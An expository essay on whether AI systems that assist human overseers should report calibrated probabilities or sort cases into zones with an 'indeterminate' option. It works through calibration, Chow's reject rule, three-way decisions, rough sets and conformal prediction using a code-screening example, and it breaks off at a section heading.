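# Should AI systems mark cases as indeterminate or report calibrated probabilities?

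## Two ways for an AI system to express doubt

AI systems help people judge, for example, whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a piece of code is safe to run. Usually a person, the overseer, reviews the system's output or makes the final decision. The system makes mistakes, and it helps the overseer a good deal to know where they are likely. Designers can convey this in two main ways. The system can give each case a probability, ideally a calibrated one, so that about 70% of the cases given 70% turn out true. Or it can sort the cases into marked zones, including an abstention zone for cases on which it explicitly declines to commit to an answer.

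### Ten code changes, shown twice

An AI system could screen the changes that a company's programmers and coding assistants propose to shared code, checking each for harmful content such as a hidden routine that steals passwords. The overseer could then block the change, clear it, or examine it line by line, which takes time. The table gives the system's probability of harm for ten changes, the mark it could show instead, and whether each change is actually harmful, which the overseer learns only later, if at all.

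| Change | Probability of harm | Mark | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | certain: harmless | harmless |
| 2 | 2% | certain: harmless | harmless |
| 3 | 4% | certain: harmless | harmless |
| 4 | 10% | possible: harmless | harmless |
| 5 | 25% | possible: harmless | harmful |
| 6 | 45% | indeterminate | harmless |
| 7 | 60% | indeterminate | harmless |
| 8 | 65% | indeterminate | harmful |
| 9 | 90% | possible: harmful | harmful |
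| 10 | 98% | certain: harmful | harmful |

The system assigns marks by a rule that its designer chose. If the likelier answer has a probability of at least 95%, the mark is "certain" and the overseer can act on the answer. From 70% up to 95%, the mark is "possible" and the system offers an answer that the overseer needs to check. Below 70%, the mark is "indeterminate" and the system offers no answer. This designer simply picked the thresholds of 95% and 70%, but a designer can also compute thresholds from how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

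Real companies also screen proposed changes for harmful ones, though far fewer than four in ten are harmful. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a system at the software company Datadog, where people propose nearly 10,000 changes a week. A language model labels each change benign or malicious and writes out its reasons. An early prototype had a false positive rate of over 10%, which at that volume would mean about a thousand false alarms a week. Six months of work brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a later version in which a cheap model clears most changes and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger model that can look up the author's history and earlier commits. On 690 test changes, this cut the false alarms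 from 17 to none. The first model in effect marks the suspicious changes as undecided, but another model reviews them instead of a person. The alerts that reach people give a verdict and a reason, but no probability and no mark for undecided cases.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a simple test of calibration: over a set of cases, the probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur. The ten probabilities in the table pass this test, since they add up to 4 and four changes were harmful. A stricter and more common requirement applies the test separately to each group of cases given the same probability. Ten cases are too few for that, since each probability occurs only once. Höltgen also shows roughly how many cases a check needs. If a system's probabilities are off by 0.2 on average,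 at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an error below 0.05 and make the system look well calibrated. With samples of 500, that limit falls to 0.4%.

Calibration alone is not enough. Imagine a second system that gives every one of the ten changes a probability of 40%. Its numbers also add up to 4, and it passes even the strict test, because 40% of the cases given 40% were harmful. Yet the overseer learns nothing from it about which change to open first, and under the designer's rule all ten changes would be indeterminate. What this system lacks is sharpness, also called refinement: its output does not vary with the case. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) separates the two qualities by splitting a forecast's mean squared error into three terms:

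error = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + miscalibration

The constant forecast has zero sharpness and zero miscalibration, so its error equals the variance of the outcomes, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The probabilities in the table have an error of 0.127. For yes-or-no events, this error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a real case, in which predictions of whether each of 100 language-model answers was correct scored 0.147. A constant forecast of 62%, the share of correct answers, scored 0.236.

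Marks need their own measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system commits itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the table, the system answers on seven of the ten changes, so coverage is 70%. One of those seven answers is wrong (change 5, a harmful change marked "harmless"), so selective risk is one in seven, or 14%. If the system had given the likelier answer on all ten, it would also have got change 7 wrong, for an error rate of 20%. A stricter reader may not count "possible" as a commitment, since the overseer has to check the answer anyway. If only "certain" answers count, coverage drops to 40% and selective risk to zero. Either count is defensible, but a figure for selective risk means little unless the reader knows which count it uses.

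When harmful cases are rare, a worthless system can score well on both coverage and selective risk. Suppose one change in 10,000 is harmful and the system gives every change a 0.01% probability of being harmful. The designer's rule then labels every change "certain: harmless". Coverage is 100%, selective risk is 0.01%, and every attack gets through. Lamb and colleagues guard against this by also reporting balanced accuracy, which gives the rare malicious changes, as a group, the same weight as the common benign ones. Their system scores above 99.3% on plain accuracy and above 93.5% on balanced accuracy.

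### Refusals, hedges and the user's own threshold

Other outputs, such as refusals on policy grounds, can resemble an abstention zone. A language model may refuse to assess a code change because it contains a working exploit and the model's rules forbid discussing exploits, even if the model could confidently classify the change as harmful. The literature often groups such refusals with expressions of doubt. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), for example, counts both as abstention. The two seem related inside a model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three causes of declining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. For each cause, they built pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant detail and computed the average difference in a small model's internal activity. Adding that difference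 to the model's activity made it decline more often, and the difference for one cause also changed its behaviour on the others. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often may therefore also make it leave more ordinary cases undecided, though the experiment did not test training.

A verbal hedge keeps the answer but softens it, and readers have to guess by how much. In the human ratings that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses, the median reader takes "almost certain" to mean 95%, and the middle half of readers put it between 90% and 98%. Marks such as "certain" and "possible" are also ordinary words, but they come from a short fixed list with a stated rule for each, so anyone can count how often a given mark was wrong. Benchmarks do not always distinguish hedges from abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which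 tests whether models decline questions that have no answer, instructs its automated judge to count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention.

The hardest distinction is between an abstention zone and a threshold that the user applies afterwards. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately. Its model gives a probability to each answer on a list, which for knowledge questions can include "I don't know", and it learns in training when to choose that answer. Separately, the user can defer, which means setting aside any answer whose probability is too low and handing the case to a person. Accepting every answer gives 81.5% accuracy, while accepting only those with a probability of at least 0.9 keeps 56% of the answers and raises accuracy to 97.4%. A user who has the probabilities can therefore create zones at any time. If the system marks cases as indeterminate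 instead, its designer has already set the boundary, and the overseer may never see the number behind it.

"Indeterminate" can also be the correct answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. In a fifth of the audits, the reference verdict was indeterminate because the record lacked data or the case was medically ambiguous. An agent succeeded on such a case if it returned the right kind of "indeterminate". Whether a clinician should then review it was a separate decision.

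Most research uses a simpler scheme than the three marks, with two firm zones and an undecided zone between them. *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions* (2023) presents the theory of three-way decisions, in which two thresholds divide cases into positive, negative and boundary regions. *Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models* (2019) interprets these as acceptance, rejection and non-commitment. Laboratories also use this scheme. *Performance characteristics of Fungitell STAT™* describes a blood test for fungal infection in which an index of 0.74 or less is negative, 0.75 to 1.1 is indeterminate, and 1.2 or more is positive. If the code-screening system followed this scheme with its 70% threshold, "certain" and "possible" would merge, and change 5, with its 25% chance of harm, would look as safe as change 1. Results from such studies are relevant to the "indeterminate"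 mark but give little support to the split between "certain" and "possible".

### The case for marked zones

Marking cases as indeterminate is appealing largely because it could reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* distinguishes commission errors, in which people comply with a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because no alert came. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very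 experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A system that marked those 12 cases as indeterminate would have given the readers no wrong suggestions to follow.

That thought does not yet amount to an argument that marks improve oversight. Reconstructed in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system can place the marks where its errors are.
2. Little that the overseer needs is lost when the probability goes.
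3. Overseers decide better with marks than with numbers.
4. An overseer told that a case is indeterminate judges it at least as well as without the system.

If a system's errors fall evenly across its zones, marking cases "indeterminate" lowers coverage without making the remaining verdicts more accurate. The figures from Allahyar and colleagues are encouraging, since errors quickly become rarer as the model's probability rises. Agents on longer tasks do worse. Chatrath and colleagues measured how often an agent's stated confidence was higher on a correct verdict than on a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Their 16 agents ranged from 56% to 71%. The more accurate agents did not do better on this measure, which had a correlation of −0.12 with accuracy. So a buyer cannot infer from a system's accuracy that it will mark the right cases.

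How much the overseer loses without the probability depends on how they would have used it. Changes 4 and 5 carry the same mark, but their probabilities are 10% and 25%. An overseer who wants to examine every change above 15% can't tell them apart by the mark, so they have to read both or neither. A system could avoid this loss by showing the mark and the number together, but the overseer may then go back to reading the numbers.

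Measurements of an AI system cannot show whether people decide better with marks or what they do with an indeterminate case. The second question is easy to overlook because evaluations often assume an answer. Chatrath and colleagues assume that human reviewers get 90% of the cases sent to them right. On that assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 must send 39.2% of its audits to review to meet a reliability target of 76%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 must send only 29.6%, although the two are almost equally accurate on their own. For another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, the result holds only if reviewers are right at least 89% of the time. The researchers note that the cases a system sends to review may be harder than average, which makes a constant 90% optimistic.

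Two of the four premises must hold for marks to improve on a plain answer: the marks must fall on the cases the system would otherwise get wrong, and the overseer must be able to handle the undecided cases. The other two, about lost information and how people decide, matter only for the claim that marks are better than a calibrated probability.

### The case for the probability

The opposing view is that the system should report the probability and let the overseer choose the threshold. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, defends it in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017). He argues that sorting cases into classes mixes a prediction with a decision and keeps the person who bears the consequences from weighing them. Two overseers may reasonably choose different thresholds. One who guards a payment system may want to examine any change with a 5% chance of harm, while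 one who guards an internal prototype may let 30% pass. A single set of marks applies one threshold to both, and someone has to revise it whenever the consequences of a mistake change. An overseer who sees the probability also knows the chance of a mistake, which is 10% for clearing change 4.

Höltgen shows formally that if a person minds each kind of mistake the same amount in every case, and the forecasts are calibrated at each level, then the threshold for acting that looks best given those preferences also gives the best total result. For someone who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing, the threshold for taking an umbrella is a 25% chance of rain. Other people can use the same forecast with different thresholds.

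Harrell mainly objects to forcing a choice between two classes, and he accepts indecision. When the probability of disease is in the middle, he writes, the best decision is often "no decision; get more data". But he objects to letting the system decide where the middle begins, because that depends on the losses from each possible choice, which only the person making the decision knows.

This position also depends on probabilities that are calibrated on the cases at hand. Calibration can vary a good deal within one model. Allahyar and colleagues report an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.8 percentage points on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions. The position also requires an overseer who has a threshold in mind and applies it consistently, which at Datadog's volume means applying it to thousands of changes a week.

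## How costs and missing evidence define an undecided zone

A designer can define an undecided zone as the cases for which a check costs less than the mistakes an immediate decision would risk, or as the cases that the available evidence cannot separate, whatever a mistake would cost. The choice matters to the claim that an overseer loses little when a mark replaces the probability. A zone based on costs adds nothing to a calibrated probability, but one based on evidence can, because the evidence behind two cases can differ in ways that a single probability does not show.

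### Chow's reject rule

The work on costs began with machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can risk misreading a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a clerk. In 1957, C. K. Chow treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting and the general relation between error and rejection rates.

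The rule compares the average penalty for answering with the penalty for rejecting. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and r for a rejection. If the likelier answer has probability p, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The machine should therefore reject whenever 1 − p is greater than r, or equivalently when p is below 1 − r. With r = 0.2, it answers only if it is at least 80% sure. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so rejecting is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for a mistake.

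We can also use the rule in reverse, to find the costs that would justify a threshold someone picked by feel. The designer in the code-screening example marked a change as indeterminate when the more likely answer had a probability below 70%. That threshold is best only if leaving a change undecided is 30% as bad as a mistake.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the rates of error and rejection as functions of the threshold. From these formulas, one can calculate how much raising the threshold reduces the error rate. Raising it slightly from 80% moves cases with a 20% chance of error into the undecided zone. If they make up 1% of all cases, the error rate falls by 0.2 percentage points. As long as the probabilities are correct, an operator can therefore calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, without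 learning any true answers. The paper also shows that the zone's share of all cases is at most the error rate without rejections divided by one minus the threshold. If a system would be wrong on 5% of cases when it always answered, a threshold of 80% leaves at most 25% of cases undecided.

### Two thresholds from six losses

This simple form of Chow's rule suits a machine for which every misreading is equally bad, but in code screening some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose blocking a harmless change costs 10, because a programmer loses time over it, and clearing a harmful one costs 100. Suppose also that examining any change costs 2 and correct decisions cost nothing.

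The theory of three-way decisions, which Yiyu Yao and colleagues developed at the University of Regina, allows for unequal costs like these. Its vocabulary is confusing, because "rejection" here means deciding that a case does not belong to a class, whereas for Chow it means declining to decide. If the class is "harmful changes", acceptance means blocking a change, rejection means clearing it, and non-commitment means examining it. Each action can meet either of two states of the world, which makes six losses:

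| Action | Change is harmful | Change is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Block | b₁ = 0 | b₀ = 10 |
| Examine | e₁ = 2 | e₀ = 2 |
| Clear | c₁ = 100 | c₀ = 0 |

Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, derive the thresholds by comparing the actions two at a time. If p is the probability of harm, blocking costs p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀ on average, and the other two actions have costs of the same form. Blocking is cheaper than examining when

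(1 − p)(b₀ − e₀) < p(e₁ − b₁)

The left side is the extra loss from blocking if the change turns out to be harmless, and the right side is the extra loss from examining if it turns out to be harmful, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the upper threshold. The same comparison between clearing and examining gives the lower one:

upper threshold = (b₀ − e₀) / [(b₀ − e₀) + (e₁ − b₁)] = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80

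lower threshold = (e₀ − c₀) / [(e₀ − c₀) + (c₁ − e₁)] = 2 / (2 + 98) = 0.02

So the overseer should block above 80%, clear below 2% and examine everything in between. The average costs for five of the ten changes from the earlier example show this directly:

| Change | Probability of harm | Clear | Examine | Block | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 2 | 9.9 | clear |
| 3 | 4% | 4 | 2 | 9.6 | examine |
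| 5 | 25% | 25 | 2 | 7.5 | examine |
| 8 | 65% | 65 | 2 | 3.5 | examine |
| 9 | 90% | 90 | 2 | 1 | block |

The system is 96% sure that change 3 is harmless, and the designer's original rule marked it "certain: harmless". It still belongs in the undecided zone, because a 4% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 4, which is more than an examination costs. A zone based on costs can therefore contain cases about which the system has little doubt. The zone also need not be centred on 50%. Chow's rule centres it there only because it assumes that the two kinds of mistake cost the same.

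Six of the ten changes (3 to 8) fall in the zone, and the total expected cost is 16.2. If nobody could examine any of the changes, the overseer would need a single threshold, which is 10/110, or about 9%, by Liu and colleagues' formula. The expected cost would then be 37.7, mostly from blocking harmless changes.

The width of the zone depends heavily on the price of examining. If the price is 5 instead of 2, the zone runs from 5% to 50%. At a price of about 9.1, the two thresholds meet at the single cut-off of 9%, and above that price there is no reason to have an undecided zone.

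The cost of 2 also assumes that an examination is always correct. If the overseer misses one harmful change in ten, examining a harmful change costs 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 on average. The lower threshold rises only from 2% to 2.2%, but the upper one drops from 80% to 40%, so changes 6, 7 and 8 should be blocked without examination. To set the thresholds correctly, a designer therefore needs to know how often the overseer errs on cases in the zone, which is usually harder to measure than the system's own accuracy.

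The thresholds are best only if the goal is the lowest average cost. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) restates Chow's rule for any measure of loss, so that a system abstains when the expected loss of its answer reaches the cost of abstaining. The paper then derives an alternative rule that, with a suitably matched threshold, abstains only where Chow's rule would too. This alternative averages a transformed loss, in which very large losses count for less than their full size. It would suit code screening badly, because the only reason to examine change 3 is the small chance of a very large loss.

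### The probability already contains the zone

The probability and the six losses determine which zone a case belongs to, but changes at 4% and 65% get the same mark, so readers can't work out the probability from the zone. A zone based on losses therefore carries no information about the case that a correct probability lacks.

Liu and colleagues' oil example shows how the undecided zone depends on costs. They compute thresholds for several types of oilfield, each with its own costs and revenues, and suppose that the chance of finding oil is 35% everywhere. That chance leads to further analysis at a field with thresholds of 17% and 40%, but to not investing at one with thresholds of 46% and 52%, even though the geologists' evidence is equally strong at both. At a third field, the zone runs only from 61.5% to 64.7%, so further analysis would hardly ever be worth paying for.

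A mark advises the overseer to take the action that minimizes expected loss, given the losses the designer assumed. This saves the overseer from working out the best action for every case, but the advice is wrong for an overseer whose losses differ. Someone who has never thought about how much harm a false alarm does may do better with a sensible designer's threshold than with a bare number. Whether people do is a question for experiments. Theory cannot show that the mark holds more information than the number it came from.

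### Learning the zone without the probability

This argument assumes the probability is correct, but in practice the system has to estimate it. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) object in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the best decision does not require the exact probability. If rejecting costs 0.2, the system should answer "harmful" whenever the probability of harm is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. The system only has to know which side of each threshold a case falls on. They appeal to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one.

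The method uses cost-sensitive classifiers, which give an answer on every case but are trained with unequal penalties for the two kinds of mistake. The penalties determine where the boundary between the two answers falls. In the code-screening example, if the penalty for missing a harmful change is 49 times the penalty for a false alarm, the ideal boundary is a 2% chance of harm, since 98 to 2 is 49 to 1. If the penalty for a false alarm is four times the penalty for a miss, the ideal boundary is 80%. The system blocks a change if both classifiers answer "harmful" and clears it if both answer "harmless". If only the classifier with the 2% boundary answers "harmful", the system marks the change as undecided, without having computed a probability at any step.

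When there are more than two possible answers, Charoenphakdee and colleagues train one classifier for each answer, which accepts that answer only if its probability exceeds a threshold set above 50%. At most one answer can then pass, and if none does, the system abstains.

A model that doesn't have to report probabilities can also be trained with a wider range of losses, the penalties it learns to minimise. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that certain losses that cannot yield probabilities were helpful when some training labels were wrong, and when only some of the positive examples had labels and nothing else did. Code screening is probably such a case, since nobody knows how many of the changes that passed review were harmful.

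Sousa and Cardoso (2018) point out in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* that the boundaries of two separately trained classifiers may cross. In some region, the less suspicious classifier will then answer "harmful" while the more suspicious one answers "harmless". Sousa and Cardoso prevent this by training one classifier on two copies of every example, with an extra input to tell the copies apart and different penalties for each. The system also classifies each new case twice and leaves it for review if the two answers differ. Like Charoenphakdee and colleagues, they give as their motive that estimating the probability of each class is harder than telling the classes apart.

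In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish systems that apply a threshold to a finished model's confidence from systems that learn to answer and to abstain together. Joint learning can give better results because each part adapts to the other. However, it may need a new training algorithm, while a designer can add a threshold to almost any existing model. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) similarly distinguish putting estimated probabilities into Chow's formula from learning the decision directly.

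The objection is right that a designer can build a good zone from a system whose probabilities are poor, and a comparison between marks and probabilities should not assume that both are equally easy to get right. But a mark still gives the overseer no information that a correct probability would not. The designer also has to fix the costs before training and retrain the classifiers if examinations become more expensive, whereas someone using probabilities only has to move a threshold. It can also be hard to tell which side of a threshold a case falls on. Among changes with about a 2% chance of harm, only about 20 in 1,000 are harmful, so a classifier needs a great many examples to separate a group with a 1% chance from one with a 3% chance.

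### When the estimates are wrong

Errors in the probabilities matter most near the thresholds. If the system reports 30% for a change whose true chance of harm is 50%, the error adds no cost in the example, because the overseer should examine the change at either probability. If it reports 1% when the true chance is 5%, the overseer clears the change at an average cost of 5, when examining it would have cost 2.

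Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that such estimation errors can prevent Chow's rule from reaching the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections at any single threshold. In their example, the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other in the region where the two overlap. The system then accepts cases of the first class that it should reject and rejects cases of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold would reduce the wrong acceptances but increase the wrong rejections. They propose a separate threshold for each class.

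Fumera and colleagues tested this on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers to assign each pixel to one of five classes, such as carrots, potatoes or bare soil. With separate thresholds, the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on the pixels it accepted than under Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%, and the neural network gave similar results. But they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels on which they measured the accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set better than one can, so the measured gain is probably too large. Their theorem that separate thresholds do at least as well as a single one is also weaker than it sounds, since one can always set all five to the same value.

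The finding from Fumera and colleagues' experiment counts against any claim that Chow's formula guarantees a good zone in practice, since the guarantee depends on probabilities that the system may not have. It is not evidence for marks over probabilities, because the zones in the experiment come from the same faulty estimates, and an overseer who saw the numbers could use separate thresholds too. A designer could also correct the estimates.

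### Rough sets and missing attributes

*A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, from the University of Regina, traces three-way decisions to the need to explain three regions in rough set theory, rather than to costs. Rough set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982, deals with descriptions too coarse to pick out a class exactly. If two cases have the same description but only one belongs to the class, no rule that uses only the description can classify both correctly.

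Luo, Hu and Qin (2025), in *Three-Way Decision with Incomplete Information Based on Similarity and Satisfiability*, illustrate this with six abstract objects and three attributes. Here is their table with code changes in place of the objects:

| Change | Touches login code | Author | Opens a network connection | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | new | yes | harmful |
| B | yes | new | yes | harmful |
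| C | no | known | no | harmful |
| D | no | new | no | harmful |
| E | no | new | no | harmless |
| F | yes | known | no | harmless |

The descriptions sort the changes into four groups: A with B, C alone, D with E, and F alone. The lower approximation of the class "harmful" consists of the groups in which every change is harmful. It contains A, B and C, which certainly belong to the class, as far as the table goes. The upper approximation consists of the groups with at least one harmful change, so it adds D and E, which possibly belong. D and E form the boundary region, which is the difference between the two approximations. Both answers remain open there, much as they do when a conformal set contains both. F lies outside the upper approximation and is certainly harmless.

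The boundary exists because the table lacks an attribute that would separate D from E, not because of any cost. Its size depends on which attributes the table has. If the only attribute were the network connection, C, D, E and F would all look alike, and the boundary would grow from two changes to four. With only the login attribute, it would include all six. The login attribute and the author together give the same four groups as all three attributes, so a designer could drop the network check and still group these six changes the same way.

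"Certain" has a weak meaning here, because C counts as certainly harmful based on one example, and a single harmless change with the same description would move it into the boundary. Large tables have the opposite problem, since one mislabelled example can make a group of a thousand undecided. Later versions of the theory therefore tolerate some errors and treat the share of a group that belongs to the class as a probability. For D and E, that probability is 50%.

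Liu and colleagues note that an upper threshold of 1 and a lower threshold of 0 give back Pawlak's original regions, which connects the two origins. In the table of losses, the thresholds take these values when examining a case carries no more loss than deciding it correctly. Pawlak's boundary is thus the zone for an overseer who loses nothing extra by examining a case, and who should therefore examine everything that is not completely certain. Here too, the region adds no information once the shares are known. The shares do not show how they would change with more evidence. With only the network attribute known, C and D both belong to a group in which half the changes are harmful. Knowing the author and whether the change touches login code settles C but leaves D at 50%.

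*Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions* (Yao, 2013) builds a procedure on this difference. The system first uses a coarse, easily obtained description of every case, accepts or rejects the cases it can, and examines the rest in more detail. The early stages usually have a higher threshold for acceptance and a lower one for rejection, because a better description is still to come. At the last stage, the system has to accept or reject every remaining case. Doctors work this way when they treat some patients at once, send others home, and order further tests for the rest.

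Whether this saves resources depends on how many cases the coarse look settles. If a coarse look uses 1 unit and a detailed one uses 10, examining 100 cases in detail uses 1,000 units. If the coarse look settles 80 of them, only the other 20 need a detailed look, and the total is 100 + 200 = 300. If it settles only five, the total is 1,050, which is more than examining every case in detail from the start. Datadog's two-model screening system relies on the same arithmetic.

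Some gaps in the evidence do not show up as a middling probability. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple to tell them apart, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Novel cases can come from a broken sensor, gradual change in the world, or someone who builds inputs to mislead the model. A model may still report an extreme probability when it extrapolates to such a case. Suppose the screening system reports a 1% chance of harm for a change in a programming language it has hardly seen. The cost rule would clear the change. A separate check on how similar the change is to the training data would hold it back as undecided, which would add information that the 1% does not contain.

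### What 50% leaves out

Cases that share the same probability but call for different actions are the hardest test for reporting a single number. Suppose the system reports a 50% chance of harm for each of four changes, with the same losses as before. Blocking any of them has an expected loss of 5, and clearing it has an expected loss of 50.

Whether the first change does harm depends on a random draw that the program makes after release, with even odds. The 50% is exactly right, and nobody can improve on it before the draw. An examination would cost 2 and the overseer would learn nothing from it, so the best action is to block the change at once. In another change, one scanner finds a password-stealing routine and a second scanner with an equally good record finds nothing. An overseer who looks at the lines in question will probably find out which scanner is wrong, so it is worth spending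 2 to avoid an average loss of 5.

The third change is in a language that neither scanner can parse, and the system reports 50% because it has no evidence. An examination is worthwhile here too, but only if the overseer can read the language. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, a system with no evidence about a particular change should report 0.01%, not 50%. That figure would be calibrated over ordinary changes and fall far below the 2% threshold. Missing evidence can therefore look like great confidence that a change is safe, which makes it more dangerous than the other three.

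The fourth change sends usage statistics to an outside supplier, and the company has never decided whether that counts as harm. Reading the code more carefully won't settle the question, because someone has to decide what the rule is. A probability doesn't suit this case as it suits the coin, since nobody can check its calibration until there is a fact about whether harm occurred. Yao's theory excludes such cases because it assumes that each case has a true state, whether or not anyone can determine it. The theory allows non-commitment as a third action, but this change would need a third state of the world.

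So an overseer can't tell from 50% alone whether to block a change, read the code, find a colleague or write a policy. A bare "indeterminate" has the same problem, because it also fits all four changes. The mark is more informative only if the designer reserves it for one of these situations or splits it into kinds, as in the audits of patient records where an agent had to return the right kind of "indeterminate".

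A defender of probabilities can also supply the missing information with a second number. For the first three changes, the useful number is q, the chance that an examination will settle the matter. If the examination succeeds, the loss is 2. If it fails, the overseer blocks anyway, which adds an average loss of 5 and brings the total to 7. Examining therefore has an average loss of 7 − 5q, and it is better than blocking immediately if q is above 40%. For the coin q is zero, for the disagreeing scanners it may be 90%, and for the unreadable language it depends on who is on duty.

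Other second numbers would provide some of the same information. The number of similar cases behind an estimate shows how much one new case could change it. If half of the similar changes were harmful, one more harmful change raises the share from 50% to 67% when there were two cases, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point when there were 2,000. A measure of distance from the training data would flag the unfamiliar language. The system can even handle the question with no answer by adding "the rule does not cover this" to the possible answers and giving it a probability.

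To report both numbers, the system has to estimate q as well as the probability of harm, from records of past examinations that many organisations do not keep, and the overseer has to combine two figures instead of reading one. A short stated reason, such as "the two scanners disagree about lines 40 to 52", may be easier to produce and, unlike q, shows the overseer where to look. But a designer can add such a reason to a probability as easily as to an indeterminate mark.

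## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

Chow's rule and the loss-based thresholds are only as good as the probabilities they start from. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed from the late 1990s, treats those probabilities as rough scores. It checks them against past cases and returns a conformal set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one at a rate the designer chooses. For a yes-or-no question, the set can hold one answer, both or neither, and a designer can treat anything but a single answer as abstention. An undecided zone built this way has a guarantee that holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate. But the guarantee applies to all the sets together, and an overseer mostly wants to know how often the single answers are right.

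### Building the sets

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some calibration cases, which the model did not train on and whose answers are known. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Suppose the designer of the code-screening system has 99 past changes with known answers and accepts an error rate of 10%.

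1. For each of the 99 changes, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.70.
4. For a new change, include every answer whose score is at most 0.70, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

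This works because, if the new change is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true answer is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A poor model gets larger sets, because it often gives the true answer a low probability, which raises the 90th score and lets more answers in.

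With very few calibration cases, the procedure can't produce useful sets. For eight cases, the position would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. Every set then has to contain every answer, which still satisfies the guarantee.

### One answer, both or neither

At a cut-off of 0.30, the prediction sets for changes 6, 7 and 8 from the earlier table contain both answers, and the other seven sets contain one. The designer's 70% threshold marked the same three changes as indeterminate, because both answers can reach 0.30 only if neither is above 0.70. The conformal procedure sets the threshold by counting past errors, whereas the designer picked it by intuition and Chow would have computed it from the losses assigned to errors and abstentions. Nine of the ten sets contain the true answer. The exception is the set for change 5, which was harmful although its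 predicted probability of harm was only 25%.

Suppose the 90th score had instead been 0.35, so that an answer needs a probability of at least 0.65 to be included. The model gives change 6 a 55% probability of being harmless and a 45% probability of being harmful. Neither reaches 0.65, so its set is empty, whereas at a cut-off of 0.30 it contained both answers, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

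*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set with both answers as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. That reading would mislead an overseer with the score used here. Change 6 is an ordinary ambiguous case at either cut-off, and the change written in an unfamiliar programming language, which the model gave a 1% chance of harm, gets the single answer "harmless" at both. The reading fits better if the score measures distance from known examples, because a novel case then scores badly under every answer.

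Empty sets can also appear because the model is accurate. If it would be wrong on only 4% of cases and the designer allows errors on 10%, the cut-off can rise until some of the least certain cases have no answer left. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives an example in which the allowed error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty. An empty set always counts as an error, so these sets account for all the allowed errors, and most of the remaining predictions are probably right.

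### What 90% set coverage leaves open

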